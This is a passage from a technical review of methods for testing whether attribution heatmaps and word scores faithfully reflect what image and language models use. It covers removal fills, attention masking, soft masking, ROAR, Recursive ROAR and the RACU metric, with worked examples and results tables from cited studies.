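What replaces the removed regions also affects how well a removal test distinguishes between heatmaps. One study removed the top-ranked regions according to four heatmaps: LIME on the network itself, LIME on a copy trained from different random starting values, LIME on the other architecture, and a random heatmap. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predicted label at about the same rate. On the transformer with dropped patches, the network's own heatmap changed the label soonest, the copy's came second, and the other two had little effect. A good test should produce this order, because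 a copy should rely on similar but not identical evidence. This comparison is a good way to check a removal test because it doesn't require knowing in advance which regions the network uses.

For ResNet-50, LIME's heatmaps may have been no better than random, or the test may have damaged the images too much to show a difference. Jain and colleagues show that the black squares themselves caused most of the change in the label, so the failure is weak evidence about how faithful any of the heatmaps was.

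Leaving patches out of a vision transformer's input helps, but a transformer that receives black patches can go wrong like any other network. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show one that detects a brain tumour in a scan but changes its prediction to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts and leave the tumour visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs, $q_c$, with how often it does so on clean ones, $p_c$:

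$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model calls half of the clean scans healthy and 90% of the masked ones, the result is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. If the proportions don't change, the result is 0. Some shift is legitimate, because a scan looks healthy when its tumour is covered. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also tried leaving the central patches unmasked, since tumours are most likely to be there, and the shift towards "healthy" persisted. Their remedy adjusts the model's outputs without changing the network.

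### Masking inside the attention computation

Leaving out a patch is equivalent to masking it in every attention layer. The tester sets the raw score for that position to minus infinity before the softmax. That position's share of attention becomes 0, and the other shares grow to add up to 1. In the earlier example "a dull film", with raw scores of 0, 2 and 1, masking "dull" gives "a" a share of 0.27 and "film" 0.73, and the weighted average rises from −1.9 to 0.29. Nothing replaces "dull" in the average. The remaining positions keep their markers, so the model may still detect where something is missing.

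Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this with three ordinary replacements on breast MRI scans. Their network classified scans of a single breast as no lesion, benign or malignant. A pretrained vision transformer turned each slice of a scan into a vector, and a second transformer combined the vectors.

They tested seven attribution methods: last-layer attention, attention rollout and five class-specific methods. The class-specific methods are Grad-CAM, gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM (attention maps weighted by gradients), GMAR (rollout with heads weighted by gradients) and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that keeps a separate gradient for each location. They removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

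| Removal order | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(GMAR came out close to Grad-SAM with the first three replacements. For attention masking, the paper gives it two different scores, 0.412 and 0.445, in two places.)

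With black patches, Grad-CAM and a random order score almost the same. With attention masking their scores are far apart, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.314 to 0.358 for Grad-CAM and 0.479 to 0.546 for the random order). Nearly all of the change comes from the random order, because removing random patches does much less harm when they are masked than when they are blacked out. In the black column, every score lies between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the one third that a three-class model would average with no information. The first few black patches are probably enough to make the model's predictions uninformative, whichever patches they replace.

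Poolpol and colleagues rescaled the scans so that a typical value was near 0, then used −10 for black and +10 for white, both outside the range of the test scans. Their figures show heatmaps doing about as well as random only when the replacement is black, although they write that this happens under replacement with a fixed intensity. Grad-CAM is clearly distinguishable from random when the replacement is white or the darkest value in the scan. Among ordinary replacements, a value that occurs in the scan would have worked reasonably well.

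The replacement also changed which method came first. Gradient attention rollout led by 0.001 with black as the replacement, Grad-CAM led by 0.004 with the darkest value and by 0.010 with white, and the two tied under attention masking. These margins are well inside the confidence intervals, so the results support ranking these two methods as the best of the class-specific group but don't show which of the two is better.

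In a second comparison, Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the gradient methods benefit from being given the class to explain. They made class-agnostic versions by averaging each method's heatmaps over the three classes, using the gradients' absolute values, and tested everything again with attention masking.

| Method | Deletion, class-specific | Deletion, class-agnostic | Insertion, class-specific | Insertion, class-agnostic |
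|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

Higher insertion scores are better. The attention scores trail the best gradient methods by about 0.07 in both tests when those methods use class information, but the gap almost disappears when they don't. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage comes from the class information rather than from how the method builds its heatmap. That seems right for gradient attention rollout. Grad-CAM, however, falls nearly to chance on deletion and does much worse than plain attention, so averaging may also have damaged it in some other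 way. They don't claim that their conversion is the best one. For a radiologist who wants to know why the model predicted "malignant", the class-specific scores are the relevant ones anyway.

The study is small, with 116 test scans, one dataset and one architecture, and the model was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a heatmap should reflect what a model does even if the model is poor. But a model with low confidence has less confidence to lose, and the methods could rank differently on a better model. The difference between black patches and attention masking is large enough to be credible despite these limits, at least for fills as extreme as theirs.

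### Soft masking of words

Removing words from a text can also produce strange inputs, and one response is to remove them at random, in proportion to their scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, credit this idea, soft masking, to a 2024 paper by Zhao and Shan. Suppose every word has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. For each word the tester draws a number $e_i$, which is 1 with probability $s_i$ and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the word's vector by it:

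$$x'_i = e_i x_i$$

The test keeps a word with a score of 0.9 nine times out of ten and a word with a score of 0.1 one time in ten, so it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

To see how much the output has moved, the tester compares the model's probabilities for the next token, $p_k$, with the new ones, $p'_k$, using the Hellinger distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_k \big(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p'_k}\big)^2}$$

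It is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if they have nothing in common. Let $D_0$ be the distance when every word vector is zero, $D_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when words survive with probability $s_i$, and $D_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when they survive with probability $1 - s_i$. Then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{drop}}}{D_0}$$

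and higher is better for both, unlike ordinary sufficiency. If $D_0$ is 0.8 and $D_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.2, soft sufficiency is 0.75.

The name is slightly misleading, because each draw still contains vectors of zeros, which don't correspond to any word. Only the average over many draws is smooth. Huang and Chan concede that these inputs may still differ from natural text.

Their main objection is that the test does not hold the amount of text constant. A method whose scores are high on average keeps more words, and keeping more words preserves the output. They show the effect on IMDB film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

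| Scores | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores come out more than twice as good as attention, apparently because they keep almost five times as many words.

The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

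$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 1.16 of four words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and keep 1.8. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

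They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two open-ended writing datasets. On corrected soft sufficiency, raw attention from the last layer beat random scores on every dataset with both models. It averaged 0.493 against 0.427 for random scores with Llama, and 0.461 against 0.365 with Mistral. The correction thus reverses the earlier conclusion about attention.

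The results for soft comprehensiveness are less clear. Attention's averages are close to random's (0.768 and 0.507 against 0.779 and 0.499), but attention beats random in seven of the ten comparisons. It does worse than random with both models on SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and much worse with one model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where scores are high enough to dominate the average. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, attention had the best average of all the methods on soft sufficiency and the second best on soft comprehensiveness.

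Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average soft comprehensiveness for all three models. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it combines by what scored best on each dataset and model, so its lead needs independent confirmation. No method dominated on soft sufficiency. Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when the target kept more than half of the words. They don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words wrongly.

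Attention looks better when only the ranking of the words counts. In an ordinary deletion test that records how soon the predicted label changes, attention had the best average on Mistral (0.302, against 0.238 for random; higher is better). Its weights seem useful for ranking words but not for estimating how likely each word is to matter.

When a transformer receives altered words, its attention weights can be recomputed or held fixed. In all of these results the model recomputed them from the altered text, so other words could take over the attention a missing word used to get. Huang and Chan also ran a version with fixed attention, reusing the weights from the original text. Recomputing the weights measures the full effect of losing the word, including the model's adjustments. Fixing them isolates what the word's content contributed under the original weights, much as value zeroing does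 within one layer. This leaves out the word's influence on where the model attends, and it combines weights and content that the model would never produce together, an objection Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised about swapped attention weights.

With fixed attention, three gradient-based methods (plain gradients, input times gradient and DeepLIFT) beat raw attention on soft sufficiency in both of the smaller models. Huang and Chan take this as a sign that the model attends to some words that have little effect on its output. But the gradient-based methods lead by at most 0.015, and the test covers only last-layer attention, so it is weak evidence against attention scores in general.

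### A case where the choice made no difference

In text, the replacement doesn't always affect the ranking of attribution methods. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) tested this in *SyntaxShap* while evaluating their own method, which estimates a word's importance by adding it to groups of other words that follow the sentence's grammatical structure. They kept each method's top-scored words, hid the rest and measured how much the probability of the predicted next word fell. They tried both setting the attention to the hidden words to zero and replacing them with random words from the vocabulary.

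The methods ranked in the same order under both kinds of replacement, on Mistral 7B and on the older, much smaller GPT-2. On GPT-2, random words made all the explanations look slightly less faithful. Amara and colleagues attribute this to the new words changing the meaning of the remaining words.

The choice of model mattered much more. On one set of general statements, they kept half the words and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next words changed, where lower is better. On GPT-2, leave-one-out scored 0.257, compared with 0.572 for random scores. On Mistral, leave-one-out scored 0.760, which was worse than the 0.711 for random scores.

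The sentences had only 5 to 15 tokens, and every method except the random control scores words by hiding some of them and recording the output, so none gained much over the others by resembling the test. The study did not include gradients or attention weights. Picard and colleagues saw the ranking of image heatmaps change with the fill when the heatmaps came from different kinds of methods.

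## Removing pixels and retraining the model

The fills in the last section are meant to make altered images suitable for a network that was never trained on images with gaps. The alternative is to keep a simple fill and train a new network on images that contain it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue for retraining on the grounds that a grey pixel is uninformative only to a network that has learned to treat it as uninformative.

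A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly got 0.5% right when 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced with the average colour. A new ResNet-50, trained on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. So of the 76 points that the original network lost, about 63 came from its unfamiliarity with the altered images and 13 from missing information.

### The ROAR procedure

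Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test of attribution methods, ROAR (Remove And Retrain):

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace the top-scored 10% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random values, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
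5. Repeat step 4 until there are five networks, and average their accuracy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.

A larger drop in accuracy means a better method. Hooker and colleagues ran the same procedure with two controls, a random choice of pixels and a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges. Neither control uses the trained network, so a method that does should beat both.

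The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, half of them for a reverse test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Sarpong and Commey report that the computation required has confined ROAR to small-scale use, but they still consider it one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for out-of-distribution inputs.

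### A check with 16 features

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. Each example has 16 features, and its label depends on whether a hidden number $z$ is positive:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The vector $a$ is nonzero only in its first four entries, so only four of the 16 features depend on $z$. All 16 share a much larger disturbance $\eta$, and each has a little noise $\epsilon$ of its own. The classifier is a linear model fitted by least squares.

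Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed and removal of the four informative ones began. They conclude that only the test with retraining reveals a bad ranking.

A smaller example suggests that a retrained model can do well without a feature the original model relied on. Take three features, $x_1 = z + \eta$, $x_2 = 2z + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$. The third contains no information about $z$, but a model can use it to cancel the disturbance $\eta$, since $(x_2 - x_3)/2 = z$. Least squares learns very nearly this formula if each feature also has a little noise of its own. Setting $x_3$ to 0 makes the fixed model output $z + \eta/2$, which introduces errors. A retrained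 model can use $x_2 - x_1$ instead, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The 16-feature data have the same structure, so the linear model will generally have given weight to the uninformative features to cancel $\eta$. Some of the fall in accuracy without retraining therefore correctly reflected the model's use of those features. ROAR was right that they contain no information about the label, but faithfulness concerns what the model used, so the check supports retraining less clearly than it seems to.

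### Results on three image collections

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). One of the methods they tested, guided backpropagation, is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks retrained with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy is better for the method.

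| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Squared SmoothGrad (on gradients) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

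After retraining, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues write that this holds at every level of removal, but in their figures guided backpropagation does slightly better than random when 10% of pixels are removed (72.29% accuracy on ImageNet against 72.65%, where lower is better). Without retraining, all three had looked effective because accuracy fell steeply no matter which pixels were removed.

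The two successful methods are variants of SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from several copies of the image (15 here), each with different random noise added. Squared SmoothGrad squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If one pixel has gradients of 3, −3, 2 and −2 over four noisy copies, and another has 1 every time, SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, so the second pixel ranks higher. Squared SmoothGrad gives 6.5 and 1, and VarGrad gives 6.5 and 0, so both rank the first pixel higher, because its gradients are large but vary in sign.

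Ordinary SmoothGrad did very badly. Networks retrained without the 90% of pixels that its averaged gradients ranked most important still reached 65.02% accuracy on Birdsnap and 83.14% on Food 101, within two points of their accuracy on whole images.

Squaring without averaging brought the three basic methods only slightly above random, so squaring alone can't account for the large gains of squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues don't determine the reason for these gains. They observe that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, and ROAR may favour such blurry masks for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

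The experiments used ResNet-50, which has no attention weights, so the finding that popular attribution methods do no better than random doesn't extend to attention heatmaps.

### What a fall in accuracy shows

If accuracy falls well below that of the random control, Hooker and colleagues think it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model.

If accuracy stays high after retraining, the removed pixels may have been useless to the original model, in which case the attribution method's low score is correct. Or the same information may also be present elsewhere in the image. Suppose a network recognises zebras by the stripes on their flanks, and a heatmap correctly marks the flanks. A new network trained without the flanks can learn to use the stripes on the legs, so the heatmap scores badly even though it is correct.

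Hooker and colleagues address redundancy by testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed. This works if the attribution method ranks all the copies highly. But if the original network ignored the legs, a faithful method will rank them low, and they will remain until nearly all the pixels have been removed.

One can also recompute the scores on the retrained network before removing more pixels. Hooker and colleagues say this is necessary for models that ignore some inputs, such as decision stumps, because a random ranking can otherwise appear better than the best possible one. They consider it unnecessary for deep networks, where every input can contribute.

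Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, are less confident. They point out that standard machine learning theory doesn't guarantee that a trained network uses all the relevant evidence, or uses it in proportion to its value. The random control supports their concern, because a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet. A photograph therefore contains far more evidence than a classifier needs, and the classifier could ignore much of it.

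### The retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the objection that ROAR doesn't measure the network the scores are supposed to explain. They reply that we can still learn something about the original network if accuracy falls well below the random control.

The reply works best when the network relies on most of the available evidence. It works badly for the husky classifier of the last section, which uses only the snow. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, but once the snow is removed, the retrained network learns to recognise the dog and accuracy hardly falls. A heatmap that marks both dog and snow would score much better, although it is wrong about what the original network uses. ROAR gives high scores to methods that find everything that could help predict the label, but a user who suspects that a network has learned a shortcut wants to know which evidence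 that network relies on.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) use retraining in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* and say its major limitation is the assumption that networks trained on the altered images learn the same features as the original. To support this assumption, they cite research in which separate training runs of one design learned similar features. That research is somewhat reassuring, but similar runs on the same data don't show what a network learns when the pixels the original relied on are removed.

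*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes ROAR as a test of whether the highlighted features are important over the whole dataset. A good result therefore supports a method in general, but any single heatmap from it may still be wrong.

### Top-scored against bottom-scored pixels

Other groups also found plain gradients weak. In Khakzar and colleagues' ROAR tests on Birdsnap and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the pixels that gradients highlighted had minimal importance. The results improved when the researchers first removed the neurons that contributed least to the prediction for each image, but got worse again when they removed too many. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) remark in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that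 integrated gradients tends to score relatively low in tests of this kind. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in older ones.

Shah and colleagues had no rival method to sell. They wanted to know whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones, and they thought that a comparison with random pixels didn't answer this directly. So they ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, and trained two sets of networks for each level $k$. One set saw only the top $k$ per cent of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom $k$ per cent, with zeros everywhere else. Their measure is the difference in accuracy:

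$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking gives 0 on average. A negative result means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

They applied it to ordinary networks and to networks with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause as many errors as possible. Researchers call such networks robust. The results for ordinary networks varied:

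- On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), a simple fully connected network gave positive differences at every level.
- On Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the same kind of network was no better than random at most levels.
- On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet with ResNet18, the difference was negative whenever less than about 40% of the pixels remained.

For robust networks, the difference was always positive on SVHN and Fashion MNIST and mostly positive with the ResNets. It was larger when training used larger alterations. On SVHN with 10% of the pixels left, robust networks beat the ordinary one by roughly 10 to 30 points.

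The negative results depend somewhat on the architecture. With 20% of the pixels left on CIFAR-10, the difference for ordinary networks was about −5 points for DenseNet121, 2 for InceptionV3 and 1 for VGG11, compared with about 15 for robust versions. The InceptionV3 and VGG11 results are better described as close to random than as worse than random. Filling the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros gave the same results on CIFAR-10. Retraining did matter, because without it the fully connected networks appeared to pass the test whether or not they were robust.

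Shah and colleagues also looked for a cause, using images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image had two blocks, one above the other. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a fixed pattern with no information. The digit was on top in half of the images. The networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking the uninformative block changed almost no predictions, so they relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. In ordinary networks trained on images where the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

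They call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They prove that it can happen in an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. If the signal can appear in any of five places, the gradient is equally large at all five, although each image contains it in only one.

The gradient measures sensitivity correctly here, since drawing part of a digit in the uninformative block might well change the output. But someone who reads the heatmap as a record of what the network used will think that the network relied on a meaningless pattern. This experiment doesn't involve retraining, so the objection that retraining changes the network doesn't apply. However, Shah and colleagues designed the images with this effect in mind, and the experiment can't show how much of the results on real photographs is due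 to leakage.

The problem mostly didn't occur in robust networks, whose gradients marked only the digit. Robust training lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and it is only an option for developers who can choose how to train their network, not for anyone who has to explain an existing one.

### Negative scores and the reverse test

Cai and colleagues think that ROAR treats attribution methods unfairly because of how it handles negative scores. A pixel gets a negative score when it counts against the chosen class. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so the most negative pixels stay until last, even though they can be very informative.

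In a hypothetical dataset of 100 sevens and 100 ones, a certain vertical stroke appears in 40 of the sevens and 80 of the ones. The stroke is evidence for "one", so it gets a positive score in the ones and a negative score in the sevens. Removing the top-scored pixels erases the stroke from the ones but leaves it in the sevens. The share of images with the stroke that are sevens rises from a third to all of them, so a new network trained on the modified images can learn that the stroke means "seven".

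Cai and colleagues therefore prefer the reverse test, which keeps the top-scored pixels and removes the rest, so high accuracy indicates good scores. Hooker and colleagues had found that this test barely distinguished the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR distinguished them so well partly because the successful methods, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, have no negative scores.

They ran both tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (larger colour photographs), with a different network for each. The table gives the percentage accuracy with a tenth of the pixels remaining.

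| Pixels left | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bottom tenth (ROAR) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST, top tenth | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, bottom tenth (ROAR) | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, top tenth | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL10, bottom tenth (ROAR) | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL10, top tenth | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

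In the ROAR rows, every method leaves the retrained model more accurate than random removal does, which matches the old finding. In the reverse test, every method beats random except the gradient on STL10, which ties with it.

Oddly, keeping pixels from either end of the ranking usually gives higher accuracy than keeping random ones. Hooker and colleagues also found this. On Birdsnap, keeping the top tenth by integrated gradients gave 62.64% accuracy and the bottom tenth 60.30%, while a random tenth gave about 38%. This fits the account of negative scores, but it also weakens the reverse test. In the invented example, keeping the top-scored pixels preserves the stroke in the ones and erases it from the sevens, so the stroke now identifies a "one" with certainty. Either test can raise accuracy by making a pixel's presence depend on the class.

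Subtracting one row from the other, as Shah and colleagues do, supports a more cautious conclusion. Integrated gradients has a positive difference on all three datasets (2.0, 4.3 and 11.3 points). The gradient and SmoothGrad have positive differences on MNIST and slightly negative ones on both sets of photographs. So Cai and colleagues' figures support integrated gradients but give little support to the plain gradient. Negative scores can't fully explain the plain gradient's weakness, because Shah and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores and still got negative differences.

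Cai and colleagues filled the removed pixels with the same reference value that integrated gradients uses, which tends to favour that method. They also treat the order they expected from theory, with integrated gradients first and the plain gradient last, as a sign that their test is sound. This reasoning is circular if the test is meant to find out whether the theory holds for real networks.

They also tried retraining only the last layer, on a tenth of the training images, which is about 100 times as fast as full retraining and stays closer to the original network. Keeping the earlier layers fixed partly answers the objection that retraining changes the network, but those layers were never trained on images with gaps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31.57% with the top tenth of pixels ranked by integrated gradients and 19.12% with a random tenth, compared with 83.86% and 63.34% after full retraining.

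The faster test made it practical to evaluate methods on ImageNet. On ResNet50, methods that use a reference value generally did better than those that don't. On Swin, a transformer, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from a random ordering, whether the highest- or lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight path from the reference to the image. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two inputs equal, so both gradients stay at 0 and both inputs score 0, even though changing either input alone would change the output. Adding noise along the path restored much of the method's performance on Swin, which is consistent with this explanation.

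A different integration path also seems to help in full ROAR. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a new variant of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. When half of the pixels were removed according to its scores, the retrained network's accuracy fell to about 30%, the sharpest fall among the methods compared. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, a network still reached 63% accuracy after losing a random 90% of the pixels. The two experiments may differ in network and training, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that integrated gradients and its relatives don't always do worse than random removal under retraining.

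## Removing words, retraining and scoring again

The review "The movie is great. I really liked it" expresses a positive opinion twice. If a tester masks "great" and trains a new classifier, that classifier can learn from "liked" and still call the review positive, even if the original classifier used only "great". ROAR then gives a correct explanation a bad score. Hooker and colleagues knew that redundancy could cause this, though according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) they observed no such case in practice. The problem is hard to avoid in text because people repeat themselves.

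In 2022 a group led by Andreas Madsen proposed a remedy, Recursive ROAR, and applied it to attention weights and three attribution methods. After each round of masking and retraining, the tester recomputes the scores on the retrained model before masking more words.

### How new scores expose the second word

The table gives invented scores for the example review.

| Word | Original model | Model retrained without "great" |
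|---|---|---|
| great | 0.80 | (masked) |
| really | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| liked | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| the other four words together | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Plain ROAR uses the first column throughout, so it masks "great", "really", "movie" and then "liked". Until the fourth removal, a retrained model can still learn the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy stays high. The score of 0.04 for "liked" was still right, because the original model hardly used that word. Recursive ROAR uses the second column after the first removal and masks "liked" next. The remaining text, "The movie is ___. I really ___ it", could come from a positive or a negative review.

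The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the original texts and measure its performance on the test set.
2. Use that model to score every word in every text, including the training texts.
3. In each text, mask the top-scored words, up to a fixed share such as 10% of the text.
4. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test set.
5. Score the remaining words with the new model, and mask a further 10%.
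6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until nothing is left.
7. Do the same with randomly chosen words, as the random control.

If performance falls further than it does under random masking, the method counts as faithful for that kind of model and that dataset.

The effect of recursion depends on how many useful inputs the model doesn't use. In a simplified version of the 16-feature problem from the last section, each of four features is enough to predict the label, and the other twelve are noise. The model is a decision stump, a classifier that uses only one feature. A perfectly faithful explanation gives that feature a score of 1 and the other fifteen a score of 0. Plain ROAR removes the top feature first, then the fifteen tied features in arbitrary order, so it takes 13 removals on average to eliminate all four informative features. A random order takes 13.6, so the perfect explanation looks hardly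 better than chance. With recursion, each new stump uses one of the remaining informative features and the explanation marks it for removal, so after four removals the stump can only guess.

Recursion also helps with the husky classifier that relies only on snow. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, and once the snow is removed, the retrained network relies on the dog. The new heatmap marks the dog, and removing the dog lowers accuracy, so the test no longer penalises a faithful method for marking only one of two redundant features at first. But a heatmap that wrongly marked both from the start would score at least as well, so recursion doesn't make the test any better at catching methods that mark too much.

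Recursive ROAR also moves the test further from the model being explained. In plain ROAR, every score comes from the original model, and only the accuracy comes from retrained models. In Recursive ROAR, the original model supplies the scores only for the first 10% of the masking, and each later score describes a model trained on texts with words already masked.

### Step size and cost

Scores are not recomputed within a step, so the step size determines how much redundancy the test can expose. A 10% step removes one word from a ten-word sentence, but about 18 tokens from an IMDB review of average length (179 tokens). Suppose such a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the model uses only "superb". The first step removes "superb" along with 17 words that hardly matter, while "wonderful" may stay in place until the next round. With a single step of 50%, recursive and plain removal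 would be identical until half the text was gone.

Smaller steps take more computation. With steps of 10% and five random seeds, testing one method on one dataset takes 45 training runs to cover the levels from 10% to 90%. Plain ROAR would need as many runs but can do them in parallel. The recursive rounds must run in sequence, and each begins by scoring the entire training set again, which is slow for integrated gradients.

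The extra work should help most on long, repetitive texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, single out the Diabetes and Anemia hospital notes, which Jain and Wallace also used, as long inputs with many redundancies. A discharge note can name a disease in the diagnosis, mention it again in the patient's history and imply it again by naming a drug. If the first model did not rely on one of those mentions, plain removal may leave it in place for a long time.

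### The relative area between curves

Each run of the test gives a curve of performance against the share of words masked. To compare many curves, Madsen's group reduced each to one number, the relative area between curves, or RACU. Let $x$ be the share of words masked, $p(x)$ the performance when the method chooses the words, and $b(x)$ the performance when chance chooses them. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(x) - p(x)\big)\,dx}{\int_0^1 \big(b(x) - b(1)\big)\,dx}$$

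The numerator is the area between the random curve and the method's curve. The denominator is the area an ideal ranking would achieve by immediately reducing performance to $b(1)$, the level for a fully masked text. A method no better than chance scores 0%, the ideal ranking scores 100%, and a negative score means the words the method ranked highest were less useful than random ones.

Here is a calculation with invented accuracies and steps of 25%.

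| Share masked | Random | Method A | Method B | Random minus A | Random minus B | Random minus fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 25% | 84 | 70 | 86 | 14 | −2 | 34 |
| 50% | 76 | 60 | 80 | 16 | −4 | 26 |
| 75% | 66 | 54 | 69 | 12 | −3 | 16 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

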